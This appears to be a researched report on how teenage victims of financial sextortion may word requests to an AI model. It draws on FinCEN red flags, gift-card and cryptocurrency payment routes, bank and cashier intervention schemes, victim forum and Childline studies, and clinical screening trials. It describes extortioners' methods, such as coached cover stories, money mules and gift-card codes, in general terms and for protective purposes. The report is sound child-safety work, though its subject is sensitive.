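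The country is also a poor guide because the United States is second on FinCEN's list of places where the subjects of suspicious transactions were located, and many victims pay a mule there. FinCEN describes a Delaware case in which prosecutors say a group tried to extort about $6.9 million from thousands of people and got about $1.9 million through payment apps alone. The victims were told to pay mules in the United States. An assistant that reacted mainly to foreign countries would miss victims like these and raise false alarms about teenagers from immigrant families.

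The next red flag is a series of small transfers in round amounts to people the customer has never paid before, who quickly move the money on. A teenager might ask whether he can send another $50 an hour after the first, or what the app's daily limit is. Teenagers also ask about limits when they split the cost of a trip with friends or buy secondhand sneakers from strangers. Repeated payments to the same stranger are harder to explain, but an assistant cannot see who receives them or where the money goes next.

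FinCEN also lists payment notes that suggest extortion, such as "delete the pictures" or "please stop," typically sent late at night or early in the morning. A teenager might ask an assistant whether the recipient has to read the note, or whether his parents can see it. Since extortioners increasingly dictate harmless notes, he might instead ask what to write to make a payment look like a gift to family. That question would be more worrying than one about the app's limits, because it combines a payment with a cover story. But a teenager paying for a surprise party also wants to hide the note from someone, and "please stop" can be a joke to a friend who keeps requesting a dollar. The late hour alone is weak evidence, since many teenagers are awake at 1 a.m. on a Saturday.

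### Gift cards

A victim who pays by gift card buys the card and sends the extortioner a photo of the code. Anyone who has the code can spend the balance. In *Consumer Experiences with Gift Card Payment Scams*, DeLiema, Volker and Worley (2023) interviewed 27 people who had experienced gift card scams. They explain that criminals ask for gift cards because the cards are easy to buy and can be redeemed remotely and anonymously. The victim's bank sees an ordinary purchase at a supermarket or pharmacy, or nothing at all if the victim pays cash.

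Amy Nofziger, director of victim support at AARP, the US organization for people over 50, describes criminals who empty a gift card as soon as they have the code (*Why Gift Cards Are Gold Mines for Scammers, Part 2*, an AARP podcast). Victims who phone the card company may reach only a recorded menu. Nawrocki (2023) writes in *BBB Report Highlights Growth in Gift Card Fraud, but Success Stories as Well* that no consumer who reported gift card fraud to the Better Business Bureau's institute in 2022 had recovered any money.

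However, there is a gap between buying the card and sending the code. Nofziger says shops generally won't take a card back, but a victim who hasn't yet sent the code still has the card's value. An assistant might hear from a victim during that gap, for example when the victim asks whether a photo of the code is enough or the actual card has to be mailed. Persuading the victim to wait before sending either would still save the money.

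FinCEN's red flag is several gift card purchases that are out of character for the customer, typically followed by redemption somewhere else. Before the purchase, a victim might ask which shops sell $50 Steam cards at this hour, or how many cards one person can buy. These questions are weak signs, because a gift card is the obvious way for a 14-year-old with babysitting cash and no bank card to buy a game online, and it is also a standard birthday present. Questions about sending a code to another person are somewhat stronger signs, though teenagers do text each other gift cards. The strongest sign is a mention of someone who chose the card brand and the amount and wants proof of purchase.

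### Cryptocurrency

Nobody can simply cancel a cryptocurrency payment once the network has confirmed it. Chris Bagnall, a former bank compliance officer, says extortioners increasingly push for cryptocurrency because they can move it across borders more easily (*In stopping sextortion attacks against minors, banks have role to play*). A teenager may not need a separate account to buy it. GASA notes that Cash App's teen accounts, which have an adult sponsor, allow some cryptocurrency transactions.

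The other route is a kiosk, a machine that takes cash and sends cryptocurrency to a digital wallet. The bank sees only a withdrawal, or nothing if the victim uses saved cash. Oklahoma Bankers Association's *FinCEN issues red flags list for crypto ATM frauds* (2025) summarizes a separate FinCEN notice about these machines. In 2024, the FBI received 10,956 complaints involving kiosks, 99 percent more than the year before, with losses of about $246.7 million. The average loss was about $22,500, so the complaints must come largely from adults who lost savings, and they are weak evidence about teenagers who owe $50.

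The red flag in FinCEN's sextortion notice is a customer who buys cryptocurrency through a payment app and sends it, for no apparent lawful purpose, to a wallet linked to crime or one the customer has never dealt with. Banks can pay for software that traces a wallet's history. An assistant would see something like a request to turn $100 into bitcoin and send it to a particular address today.

Most teenagers who ask about Bitcoin are probably just curious about how it works or whether the price will rise. A sextortion victim is more likely to have an exact amount in mind, an address to send it to and no interest in keeping the coins. The same might be true of a teenager buying from an online seller, so asking whose address it is would be more useful than lecturing them on the risks of cryptocurrency.

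### When the request is not about raising money

FinCEN warns that extortioners may force victims to act as money mules, who move other people's money through their own accounts. One of its warning signs is a customer, possibly a minor, who receives app payments from several strangers and quickly forwards them to another stranger. FinCEN notes that this customer may be a victim under coercion. Other mules join voluntarily after seeing advertisements for "transaction managers" or chatting with a recruiter on social media, and they typically keep about 20 percent.

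The Daily Aus' *More than 1,800 bank accounts have been linked to the criminal ‘sextortion’ of Aussie teens* gives that number for Australia alone, though not every account necessarily belonged to a mule who knew what the money was.

A coerced teenager might ask an assistant whether it is legal to receive money from a stranger and send it on, or how to open a second account. A teenager who has seen an offer of easy money would ask much the same thing, and so might one who is collecting contributions for a coach's present or whose friend has no account. Some questions will also follow a lesson on money mules, which a British schools program has taught to more than 33,000 pupils, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). It could be informative if the teenager doesn't expect a 20 percent cut, because he then lacks that reason to take part and may be under pressure or doing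 a favor.

A victim might also look for someone to remove the image, asking how much it costs to hire a hacker to delete photos from another person's phone, or whether a certain recovery company is genuine. Anyone who offers such a service may be one of the impostors FinCEN describes, so the request may involve a second crime. It also reveals more than a request for $200, because it mentions an image and someone else who has it. A teenager who wants to recover his own deleted vacation photos or a hacked game account would not usually need access to another person's phone.

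NCMEC's free Take It Down service helps victims under 18 remove nude or sexually explicit images of themselves from participating websites. Neither it nor any paid service can erase a copy on the extortioner's phone. FinCEN also advises victims to keep the extortioner's profile and messages because police can use them.

### When bank staff question a payment

Most evidence on what happens when someone intervenes concerns adults, often elderly people. It also mostly concerns scams that depend on a lie, such as a fake tax debt. Exposing the lie can be enough to stop the payment, but an extorted teenager often already knows that the recipient is a criminal.

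The UK's Banking Protocol is the largest scheme of this kind. It trains staff in banks, post offices and credit unions to recognize when a customer may be dealing with a criminal and to call the police. Surrey Police says staff look for signs that someone is pressuring or coaching the customer. UK Finance reports 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, which prevented £58.8 million in losses and led to 136 arrests. Since it began, the scheme has led to more than 81,000 calls and prevented £433 million in losses.

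One call in April 2025 came from a branch where two customers had already paid a roofing company £16,000 and had returned because it demanded another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. A second demand was also a useful sign in the cases of extorted boys.

The savings come to about £4,900 per call, far more than a teenager usually pays an extortioner. The average age of the customers helped in 2018 was 71, according to Action Fraud's *Bank branch response scheme prevents victims losing £38m to fraud in 2018* (2019). A scheme that relies on conversations at a bank counter is unlikely to reach a boy who pays from his bedroom at night. The published totals do not include the number of false alarms. It cannot be inferred from the arrest rate, about one for every 88 calls, because many fraudsters are abroad or never come near the branch.

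Training seems to make staff much more likely to act. AARP and Virginia Tech tested AARP's BankSafe course in a six-month pilot across 82 financial institutions and 500 branches. Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) reports that trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for other employees, and reported more than four times as many suspected cases. Some of the extra reports could have been false alarms, but the much larger savings suggest that many were not.

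### When cashiers question a gift card purchase

Cashiers have less time than bank staff and usually less training. In an AARP-funded study, Marti DeLiema of the University of Minnesota and graduate students posed as customers and tried to buy $400 to $1,000 in gift cards at local stores. They rolled dice to choose the checkout lane, to avoid favoring cashiers who looked easy to fool. If nobody stopped them, they said they had forgotten their wallet and left. The host of AARP's podcast reports that the sample was small, but that about two-thirds of the purchases would have gone through, even though 80 percent of the stores displayed warnings.

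When a store capped the value of a card or a purchase, some cashiers offered to split the transaction. One cashier instead told the student about a friend who had fallen for a scam, and became so worried that she called security. Managers told the researchers that such conversations hold up the line. Many cashiers had learned to look for stolen credit cards, which cost the store money, rather than for customers under pressure.

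The shoppers included students, who are closer in age to teenage victims than the Banking Protocol's customers are. But even their smallest attempted purchase, $400, was well above what most extorted minors pay. A boy buying one $50 gift card would give a cashier far less reason to ask questions.

AARP's *Working collaboratively with retailers to fight gift card fraud* advises cashiers to watch for customers who buy several cards of one brand, stay on the phone throughout or seem anxious. An assistant cannot observe any of this unless the teenager describes it. However, it can take more time with the person than a cashier can, because no other customers are waiting in line.

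It is uncertain how much a cashier's warning helps. In AARP's *Gift Card Scams* (2022), a survey of 2,179 US adults, 111 people had bought gift cards because a scammer told them to, and 25 percent of them said somebody in the store had warned them. The 111 exclude anyone who heard a warning and didn't buy the cards, so the figure doesn't show how often warnings fail. AARP says elsewhere, citing two studies from 2019, that targets avoid losing money more than half the time when a third party intervenes.

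### Customers who lie when asked

Scammers tell some victims what to say if staff question them. Nofziger has spoken to people whose scammers told them to say the gift cards were a wedding present and threatened them with an extra tax if the truth came out. The National Bankers Association likewise says in a statement that criminals often coach victims to ignore bank employees' warnings. Neither gives a rate, so it is unclear how many customers lie. According to ABA Banking Journal, banks and credit unions told the GAO that customers often ignore warnings until it is too late.

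Because extortioners may coach their victims, a reassuring answer is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If an assistant asks what a gift card is for and a teenager says it is for his cousin, he may be telling the truth or repeating what an extortioner told him to say. Pressing him for proof would treat an innocent teenager as a liar, and a victim might leave. The assistant can accept the answer and still mention where to get help if anyone is demanding the card, without requiring him to admit anything.

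### Warnings on a screen

An experiment with UK adults comes closer to an assistant's situation, because participants read text on a screen. *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021) gives preliminary results for 8,606 people. "APP" stands for authorized push payment, a transfer made by the customer. In an imitation banking app, each person considered paying a kitchen renovation bill, buying a secondhand laptop and paying a tax bill, one of which was fraudulent. Participants earned a little real money for good decisions and lost some for bad ones.

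The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the app. Some versions added text about how much the customer could lose. Others added buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. In the "risk-based" versions, the app asked more about each payment and showed warnings only when it judged the payment risky. These are the results for six of the eight versions.

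| Version of the app | People who made the fraudulent payment | Legitimate payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 57% |
| Standard with text about losses | 18% | 51% |
| Standard with extra buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard with text and buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based with extra buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made the biggest difference. The researchers suggest that people may need an easy way to stop more than they need information about fraud. The text about losses worked less well when the fraudulent payment was the last of the three, perhaps because people had grown used to the warnings. An assistant that repeats the same warning could have the same problem.

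Adding buttons to the standard app also cut legitimate payments by 14 percentage points. The risk-based app with buttons did better, with 18 fewer fraudulent payments and 14 fewer legitimate ones per 100 people than the standard app. But a third of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent. Where fraud is much rarer, the same app would discourage many more legitimate payments for each fraud it stopped. The researchers caution that some of their legitimate payments may have looked suspicious, which would exaggerate how many such payments the apps discourage.

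The benefit may not carry over to extortion either, because a teenager who cancels a payment still faces the threat, whereas a participant who canceled a fraudulent payment lost nothing. The teenager would need an alternative to paying, such as contacting NCMEC or telling an adult, which a cancel button does not provide.

Results from real banking apps are harder to interpret. National Australia Bank (NAB) reported in *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* that customers abandoned almost A$50 million in payments after scam warnings. But according to iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments*, the prompts also help customers catch their own mistakes, so the total is not all prevented fraud.

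### A bank that looks for extorted children

According to NAB's *Leading the fight against sextortion* (2024), the bank also worked with a police-led child protection center in 2023 to create daily alerts for customers under 18 whose transactions suggest sextortion. Staff review each alert, close those they find harmless and refer the rest to the center, which contacts the child. This allows police to reach victims who have told nobody.

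NAB does not say how many alerts there were, how many victims they identified or how many were false alarms. The Daily Aus reports that sextortion reports to the police center fell from an average of 300 a month in 2023 to 93 a month in the first half of 2024. A police commander credited a national crackdown and greater public awareness, but the figures do not show how much, if anything, one bank's alerts contributed.

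## What victims write when they ask strangers for help

An assistant has little to go on besides words, unlike bank staff, who can see the payment, or cashiers, who can see the customer. The best evidence on how victims word a request comes from people who asked strangers for help on forums and helplines. Nearly all of them chose to mention the threat, so working out what a victim who hides it would write takes some inference.

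### What adults ask on Reddit

*Understanding Help-Seeking and Help-Giving on Social Media for Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Wei, Consolvo and colleagues, 2024) covers posts about several kinds of abuse, including sextortion and secretly recorded sexual images. The researchers used language models to search 5.7 million English-language Reddit posts from advice, relationship and scam forums. The models flagged about 113,000, and the researchers checked samples by hand until they had at least 40 posts for each of seven kinds of abuse. The final 261 posts include 50 about financial sextortion. The researchers removed posts by victims who appeared to be under 18.

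Of those 50 posts, 37 asked for general advice about what to do, 17 asked for help with fear or other distress, five asked legal questions, and only three asked for technical advice on stopping or tracking the images. A post could count in more than one group. Posters wanted to know whether the extortioner would carry out the threat, whether they were safe after a certain time, and how they would know it was over. Many seemed panicked, and some said they had "messed up."

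Of the 50 posts in the study, 22 gave no sum and 23 gave no indication of the victim's gender. The study has no category for questions about raising the money, so these were either rare or counted under another category. Victims who have already decided to pay may have little reason to ask a forum whether they should, and may go straight to an assistant with a question about money.

Posters often said what they had already tried, such as blocking the extortioner, reporting the account or deleting their own, and then asked what else they could do. The replies were usually sympathetic, but across all seven kinds of abuse, commenters asked for more details in only 14 of 160 threads and pointed to another community or resource in five.

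Larger forum studies contain less about how victims word their posts. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *An Analysis of Financial Sextortion Victim Posts Published on r/Sextortion* covers more than 6,500 accounts but concentrates on how the crime works. It found that extortioners demanded more money from 93 percent of victims who paid, compared with 27 percent in Thorn's hotline reports. The forum figure may be higher because users write later and because victims whose extortioner went away have less reason to post. *Online sextortion*, which draws on over 23,000 anonymous victim reports, also focuses on patterns in offenders' behavior.

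### What young people tell Childline

Childline is a free British counseling service for children, by phone and online. The NSPCC (2024), the charity that runs it, analyzed counselors' notes from just over 900 sessions in 2023/24 about blackmail or threats to share sexual images. Where the notes gave the child's gender, 68 percent of sessions were with boys. As in Thorn's survey, boys talked more about demands for money and girls about demands for images. The NSPCC summarized the children's words and changed identifying details, so its quotations are a more reliable guide to children's worries than to their wording.

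In several published accounts, victims express distress before they explain what happened. AOL's *It looks so real* describes a 17-year-old boy who told a counselor that he was scared and did not know what to do. He had sent an intimate image to a "girl" who then blackmailed him. A 15-year-old girl in the NSPCC's briefing begins by pleading for someone to help her, and a 14-year-old boy says he can't believe he is saying this. Nobody seems to have counted how often victims begin this way. If the teenager stops after the first sentence, or the listener changes the subject, the listener learns only that something is wrong.

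The children's fears suggest other questions an assistant might receive. Some were afraid of getting a criminal record, and one girl had been researching whether it was illegal to take such pictures of herself. A 16-year-old boy told Childline he felt he would need to move schools if his friends found out. A teenager could ask an assistant how to change schools, or whether a 16-year-old can get a criminal record, and not mention a photo.

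The sums can sound ordinary too. One boy paid the £20 he had toward a demand for £100, and the extortionist then told him to pay £10 a week. If he had asked how to earn £10 a week, he would have sounded like any teenager wanting pocket money. A parent told the NSPCC that their son had asked to borrow money "for no apparent reason" and showed them the messages only when they challenged him. In an NSPCC (2025) podcast, Childline team manager Danielle Harris listed unexplained requests for money and selling valuable belongings among possible signs, but warned that many signs of sextortion resemble those of other kinds of abuse.

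Sometimes the wish for money comes before the threat. A 14-year-old girl told Childline that a stranger had offered to pay her for nude photos. She had hoped for quick cash to buy nice things for herself and her mother. Once he had the photos, he threatened to post them unless she sent more. If she had asked an assistant about fast money before sending anything, she would not yet have been a victim of sextortion, but a warning could still have helped her.

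Teenagers also write to one another about sexual problems online. *Let's Talk about Sext* analyzed 4,180 posts by 12-to-17-year-olds on a mental health forum, 83 percent of which sought support. Some posters complained of receiving sexual solicitations while asking for help. Hartikainen, Razi and Wisniewski write in *Safe Sexting* that asking online is appealing partly because it is accessible and anonymous. An assistant is similarly easy to reach and can feel anonymous, even if the company keeps a record. These studies cover many sexual experiences besides extortion.

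### Indirect requests

Love146, which works against child trafficking, tells adults that a child who comes to them "probably wouldn't use the word 'sextortion'" and might only mention being scared, trapped or in trouble. This is practical advice, not a research finding, but it is consistent with research the UK's National Crime Agency commissioned for a 2025 campaign. Of the boys questioned, 74 percent did not fully understand what sextortion was.

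The requests in this table are invented. A victim could write any of them, and so could somebody else.

| Form | Possible request | Who else might write it |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble without a cause | "I'm in so much trouble, I need $100 tonight" | A teenager who has dented a parent's car |
| A friend's story | "My friend sent a girl a pic and now she wants money" | A victim's friend |
| A hypothetical | "What would happen if someone's nudes went round their school?" | A student preparing for a class discussion |
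| A technical question | "Can someone still see my followers if I block them?" or "Does deleting my account delete the chat?" | A teenager who has fallen out with a friend |
| A debt or broken object | "I broke a kid's phone and have to pay him today" | A teenager who really did break a phone |
| Unexplained secrecy | "How do I sell my console without my parents knowing?" | A teenager saving for something the parents dislike |

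A plea for help that doesn't give a reason is weak evidence of serious trouble. Huh-Yoo, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me*, searched private Instagram messages donated by young people aged 13 to 21 and found 456 conversations containing the phrase "help me." They excluded 374 as irrelevant, including 210 in which the writer was joking or otherwise had nothing personal to disclose and 101 about homework. The other 82 ranged from everyday stress to suicide. All the participants had received messages that made them or someone else uncomfortable, so serious pleas might be even rarer among teenagers in general.

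People who ask for help for a friend are often telling the truth. In Wei and colleagues' sample, 30 of the 261 posts sought help for somebody else, though a few of those posters were also victims. No one can tell from the posts how many of the friends were really the writer. An assistant doesn't need to know, because the same information helps a victim and a victim's friend.

Few victims on Reddit made technical requests, but this may not be true of victims who ask assistants for help. Forum users had already explained the threat, so they could ask what to do. Someone who wants to hide the threat may ask only about followers or deleted chats. Questions about deleting chats also matter because a victim might destroy evidence.

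There is little evidence on how often victims invent a debt or a broken phone. FinCEN's warning that extortioners dictate harmless-sounding payment notes makes it plausible that some do, but other debts are real. *Breaking the silence* (Wang, 2025) describes "nude loans" in China, in which female college students who need money give illegal lenders nude photos of themselves holding their identification. If a student cannot repay the loan, with interest of about 30 percent, the lender may publish the photos or send them to her family. A student with such a loan who tells an assistant that she owes money is telling the truth. What the lender will do if she pays late is more revealing than whether the debt exists, because a friend owed money for a broken phone would not normally threaten to publish anything.

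### Secrecy from parents

Most teenagers keep some things from their parents. Huh-Yoo and colleagues note that young people seek more independence from their parents and look to their peers for guidance. A teenager may hide a purchase because it is a birthday present, a waste of money, or none of the parents' business. One 14-year-old girl told Childline that her father's strict limits made her want to do things more.

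It helps to ask what the teenager wants to hide. A boy may not want his mother to see a $50 game purchase on her card. It is a much stronger sign that he needs help if he says she must not find out who keeps messaging him, or what will happen if he doesn't pay, though the cause might be bullying or a drug debt rather than sextortion. A victim may also mention only the money, so an apparently ordinary secret does not rule out extortion.

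NSPCC's *Insights on responses to children experiencing online harm and abuse* (2024) describes a parent who contacted the charity because her 16-year-old daughter had become very secretive about her phone. The parent had also seen messages in which the girl worried about things being "leaked." These messages pointed to a more specific problem than the secrecy, which alone could have meant a new boyfriend.

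Children have practical reasons to hide online abuse. Several told Childline that their parents had shouted at them or taken away their phones after learning of it. Other parents were supportive, but a teenager cannot know beforehand how their own parents will react.

*Problematic and Harmful Social Media Use among Adolescents Receiving Intensive Psychiatric Care* suggests that sexual threats may be especially hard to discuss at home. None of the nine patients who had been threatened with exposure of a sexual image had told a parent, compared with four of the 15 who had experienced cyberbullying or similar problems. Four of the nine had told no one. The groups are tiny and overlap, and young people in psychiatric care may differ from others in what they tell their parents.

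### The order of questions

A teenager who asks whether blocking someone also removes the photos in the chat may have broken up with a girlfriend. A teenager who asks how to make $100 tonight may want to go to a concert. If the same teenager asks both questions within an hour, these innocent explanations become less likely because extortion would explain both questions, though they could still be unrelated.

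The sequence also fits the Reddit posts, in which victims had often blocked the extortioner before asking for help. Blocking does not always work. A 16-year-old boy told Childline that his extortioner kept returning under new accounts. A victim who has tried and failed to get away may pay next.

The reverse order can mean something different. A teenager who asks how to send $80 to a sneaker seller, and the next day asks how to report an account that has blocked him, has probably paid for shoes that never came. But if he first asks for $80 without giving a reason and then asks whether someone can post a photo after promising to delete it, he may have paid an extortioner and received another demand. The assistant should therefore reconsider an earlier request when a later one suggests a different explanation for it.

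A conversation that starts casually can still lead to a serious disclosure. Of the 82 serious conversations in Huh-Yoo and colleagues' study, 77 began casually and only five began with someone offering or asking for support. But those conversations averaged more than 4,000 messages, so the first message may have come months before the plea for help. The study therefore doesn't show how soon a frightened teenager would raise the problem with an assistant.

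A question about photos and a request for money are less clearly connected if they come several weeks apart or from a shared account, where different siblings may have written them. If the service keeps no record of earlier conversations, or the teenager starts a new one to hide the connection, the assistant has only the request for $100. A student writing about sextortion could also ask about blocking, leaked photos and gift cards in a row, but would not need $100 by tonight for the assignment.

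### Whose words are missing

Forum and helpline studies miss the victims who matter most here, those who ask for money and say nothing else. Wei and colleagues used models to search for posts that discussed image-based sexual abuse. They would have excluded a post that asked only how to get $200, even if the writer needed it to pay an extortioner. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), which adapts their method to financial scams, likewise includes only posts that seek help with a scam. A boy who doesn't know the word "sextortion" is also less likely to find forums named after it.

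People who post have also had time to write an explanation. The posts in Wei and colleagues' sample averaged 285 words, whereas a request to an assistant may be a single line. Some posters later wanted to remove what they had written, and by December 2023, 99 of the 261 posts had disappeared from Reddit. The researchers reworded all their quotations to protect the writers, which is another reason not to turn published examples into a list of suspicious phrases.

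The evidence comes mostly from English speakers. Reddit's users are mainly in the US, with others in the UK, India and Canada, and Childline serves the UK. Some children who contacted Childline feared bringing shame on their family name or community. A teenager with that fear might ask how to protect their family's reputation and never mention a photo. Slang and euphemisms for nude images also differ between languages, so a literal translation could hide the clearest part of a request.

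There seems to be no research on how disabled teenagers word these requests. A short, blunt message may reflect a disability, a translation app or how someone always types, so an assistant should not infer calm or panic from style alone. The NSPCC advises adults to consider a child's age and ability when choosing their words. An assistant could do the same by using short sentences and asking one question at a time.

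## Clinics that ask young people about suicide and abuse

Doctors and nurses often have to decide whether to raise a frightening subject that a young patient has not mentioned. A boy with a sprained ankle may be thinking about suicide, and a girl who wants contraception may have a violent boyfriend. Clinicians can ask each patient directly, or give everyone the same information without asking who needs it. An assistant has a similar choice when a teenager makes a hurried request for $200. It can ask whether somebody is threatening him, or it can tell everyone who makes that kind of request what to do about such threats.

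### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Many adults fear that asking a teenager about suicide could give them the idea. Gould and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, tested this with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by care itself.) The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of two surveys, only one of which asked about suicide. Two days later, a second survey asked both groups about suicidal thoughts.

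The two groups were about equally distressed, both right after the first survey and two days later. On the second survey, 4.7 percent of the students who had already answered suicide questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the trial was too small to rule out an increase of a percentage point or two.

Among students with symptoms of depression, those asked about suicide were less distressed than those who were not. Among students who had attempted suicide before, those asked were less suicidal. PsychiatryOnline quotes Gould's suggestion that the question "may have been a relief," because students are often afraid to tell anyone.

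Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined results from 13 articles and found no significant harm. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies and found no significant effect on suicidal behavior, self-injury or distress. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) also included studies that exposed people to other suicide-related content. It found some benefits, which were twice as pronounced in adolescents as in adults, according to The Mental Elf, a site that summarizes health research. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports that repeated questions did no apparent harm even among 8-to-12-year-olds.

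There is less evidence about questions on abuse. *Adolescents' reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* cites a study of people who had recently suffered physical or sexual abuse. Six percent regretted taking part, and 45 percent found it beneficial. But people who join such a study know roughly what they will be asked, and those who would find the questions most upsetting may decline.

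Planting an idea is a smaller worry with sextortion than with suicide, because a question about blackmail cannot turn a boy who wants a concert ticket into a victim. It is more likely to make him feel accused, or to frighten a real victim into closing the chat. Gould's trial gives little evidence about either risk, because everyone in a class took the same survey and nobody had reason to feel singled out. An assistant that asks only when it notices signs of sextortion does single people out, and its question can imply that the teenager did something sexual, which a question about suicide does not.

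### How often a short questionnaire is right

Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues (2012), in *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, tried 17 questions on 524 patients aged 10 to 21 in three pediatric emergency departments and kept four, which cover wishing to die, feeling that one would be better off dead, current thoughts of suicide and past attempts. A yes to any of them is a positive result. The researchers checked the results against a longer, established questionnaire.

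The ASQ identified 96.9 percent of the patients at elevated risk (its sensitivity) and cleared 87.6 percent of the others (its specificity).

Many positive results can still be wrong if few patients are at risk. Of the 344 patients who came in for a physical problem, such as an ankle injury or a headache, 14 were at elevated risk. The published figures imply that 33 tested positive, 13 of them correctly. Staff might have overlooked all 13 without the questions. In this group, a positive result was 15.2 times as common among at-risk patients as among the rest (the likelihood ratio).

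Two later studies tested the ASQ in other groups. *Validation of the ask suicide-screening questions (ASQ) with youth* (Aguinaldo, Sullivant and Lanzillo, 2021) included a primary care clinic. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* (Brent, Horowitz and colleagues, 2023) followed emergency patients for three months. Some of the table's figures are calculated from the published ones.

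| Study | Patients | What counted as right | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and colleagues | 344 emergency patients with physical problems | Elevated risk at the time | 93% | 94% | 13 of 33 (39%) |
| Aguinaldo and colleagues | About 180 primary care patients | Elevated risk at the time | 100% | 88% | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Brent and colleagues | 2,740 emergency patients | A suicide attempt within three months | 95% | 59% | 155 of 1,217 (13%) |

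The last row is not directly comparable with the others because Brent and colleagues deliberately recruited many patients with psychiatric symptoms, who made up 40 percent of the sample. Some patients who tested positive but made no attempt may well have been suicidal, and some may have received help in time, so a result counted as a false alarm does not always mean the test was wrong.

The ASQ can also miss more cases than the table suggests. Brent and colleagues cite a study in which a single emergency department screened all its young patients and then checked who came back because of suicidal thoughts or an attempt. The ASQ's sensitivity was only 67 percent.

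Checking one set of answers against another may also make the questionnaire look more accurate than it is. A patient who hid suicidal thoughts both times would count as correctly cleared. An extorted teenager has similar reasons to hide the truth and may have been told to, so a question about threats could miss many victims even if it looked accurate in a survey.

The ASQ relies on patients' answers to four direct questions about suicide, and it can still be wrong about most of the patients it flags. An assistant that notices a deadline and a sum of money has less information, because it has to guess at a problem nobody has mentioned. It should therefore not treat its guess as a finding.

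### A card for every patient

CUES (confidentiality, universal education and empowerment, and support) is a way for clinicians to raise relationship abuse with patients who may never mention it. *An Evidence-Based Intervention to Address Domestic and Sexual Violence in Health Settings* (2019), a poster for clinic staff from the National Health Resource Center on Domestic Violence, sets out the steps.

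The clinician sees the patient alone for part of the visit and first explains what staff must report by law. The clinician then hands over two small cards, saying that all patients get them and that the second is for a friend or relative. The cards describe healthy and unhealthy relationships and list hotlines. The unhealthy behaviors include controlling the other person's money and threatening to reveal their sexual orientation. The clinician also asks whether the patient has experienced any of this. If the patient describes abuse, the clinician thanks them and offers to put them in touch with a local service that day.

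The poster reminds staff that disclosure "is not the goal." A patient who says nothing still leaves with both cards. Futures Without Violence's *The evidence behind CUES an intervention to address intimate partner violence* contrasts this with traditional screening, in which a patient may have to disclose abuse before getting any information. CUES does include a question, so the difference is not absolute, but the question is open-ended and staff ask it after giving the patient the information.

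The second card would suit a teenager who asks an assistant about a "friend" in trouble. A similar list of behaviors could help a victim who does not know the word "sextortion" recognize his situation.

### The trial in school health centers

*Integrating Prevention and Intervention* (Miller, Chopel and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of a program of this kind in health centers at Northern California high schools. The researchers randomly assigned 11 centers to the program or to usual care, but three schools then withdrew. At the remaining eight, 1,011 patients aged 14 to 19 took a survey before their visit, and 939 took a follow-up survey three months later. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime prevention programs, 771 of the patients were girls and 240 were boys.

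Staff in the program had three hours of training. They were to discuss healthy and unhealthy relationships with every patient and hand out a palm-sized brochure, with extra copies for friends. They practiced telling patients that even if this wasn't happening to them, a friend might need the information. The conversation took a minute or less with most patients. Student volunteers also put up posters in the school bathrooms and organized events.

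The program did not significantly improve any of its three main outcomes, which were recognizing abuse, intending to step in when a friend is abused, and knowing where to get help. Patients got slightly better at recognizing sexual coercion. The results were more encouraging for patients who had already experienced abuse.

| Outcome | Which patients | Program | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the clinician about an unhealthy relationship | Those who had ever been in one or been hurt by a sexual partner | 36% | 22% |
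| Any relationship abuse at follow-up | Those who reported recent abuse at the start | 65% | 80% |
| Online abuse by a partner at follow-up | Those who reported recent abuse at the start | 62% | 76% |
| Physical or sexual abuse at follow-up | Those who reported recent abuse at the start | 16% | 24% |

Patients with recent abuse also learned more about where to get help than similar patients at the other centers. However, the program had no significant effect on how many patients used such services.

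The fall in abuse is promising but uncertain. Patients at the usual-care centers were more likely to report recent physical or sexual abuse at the start (16 percent compared with 10 percent), so some of them may already have been in worse relationships. Patients who dropped out of the study were also more likely to have reported abuse. But the program might have had a larger effect if every patient had received all of it. Only 55 percent said they had received the brochure, and 69 percent said the clinician had talked about relationships.

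The trial cannot show whether a card works better than a direct question, because the program combined the two and no center relied on direct questions alone. After the training, more clinicians said they consistently assessed for abuse when patients asked for emergency contraception.

The increase in disclosure is the most useful result for an assistant, because it suggests that some victims speak up when somebody else raises the subject first. They may not speak up immediately, or to the person who raised it. One clinician suspected that a young woman was hiding something but could not get her to talk. She later brought up the card with a health educator and said she was having sex for money.

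The student volunteers found that many of their classmates did not expect privacy. One said of the staff, "I think they're gonna call my parent and tell them everything I said."

### Screening adults for partner violence

Researchers have studied direct questions about partner violence mainly in adult women. Cochrane's *Screening women for intimate partner violence in healthcare settings* reviewed 13 trials with 14,959 women. Eight trials measured how many abused women clinicians identified, and screening everyone roughly doubled that number. Two trials found no clear increase in referrals to support services, two found no reduction in violence, and one found no improvement in health. None reported harm, but most looked for it only immediately after screening.

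The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises on preventive care, nevertheless recommends screening all women of reproductive age. USPSTF's *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025) reports that three trials comparing screening with no screening, in 3,759 women, found no benefit. The recommendation relies on studies of what happens after abuse is identified. Some programs for pregnant women and new mothers reduced violence, but they involved several visits and helped with other problems, such as depression. Brief counseling and a list of services generally did not help.

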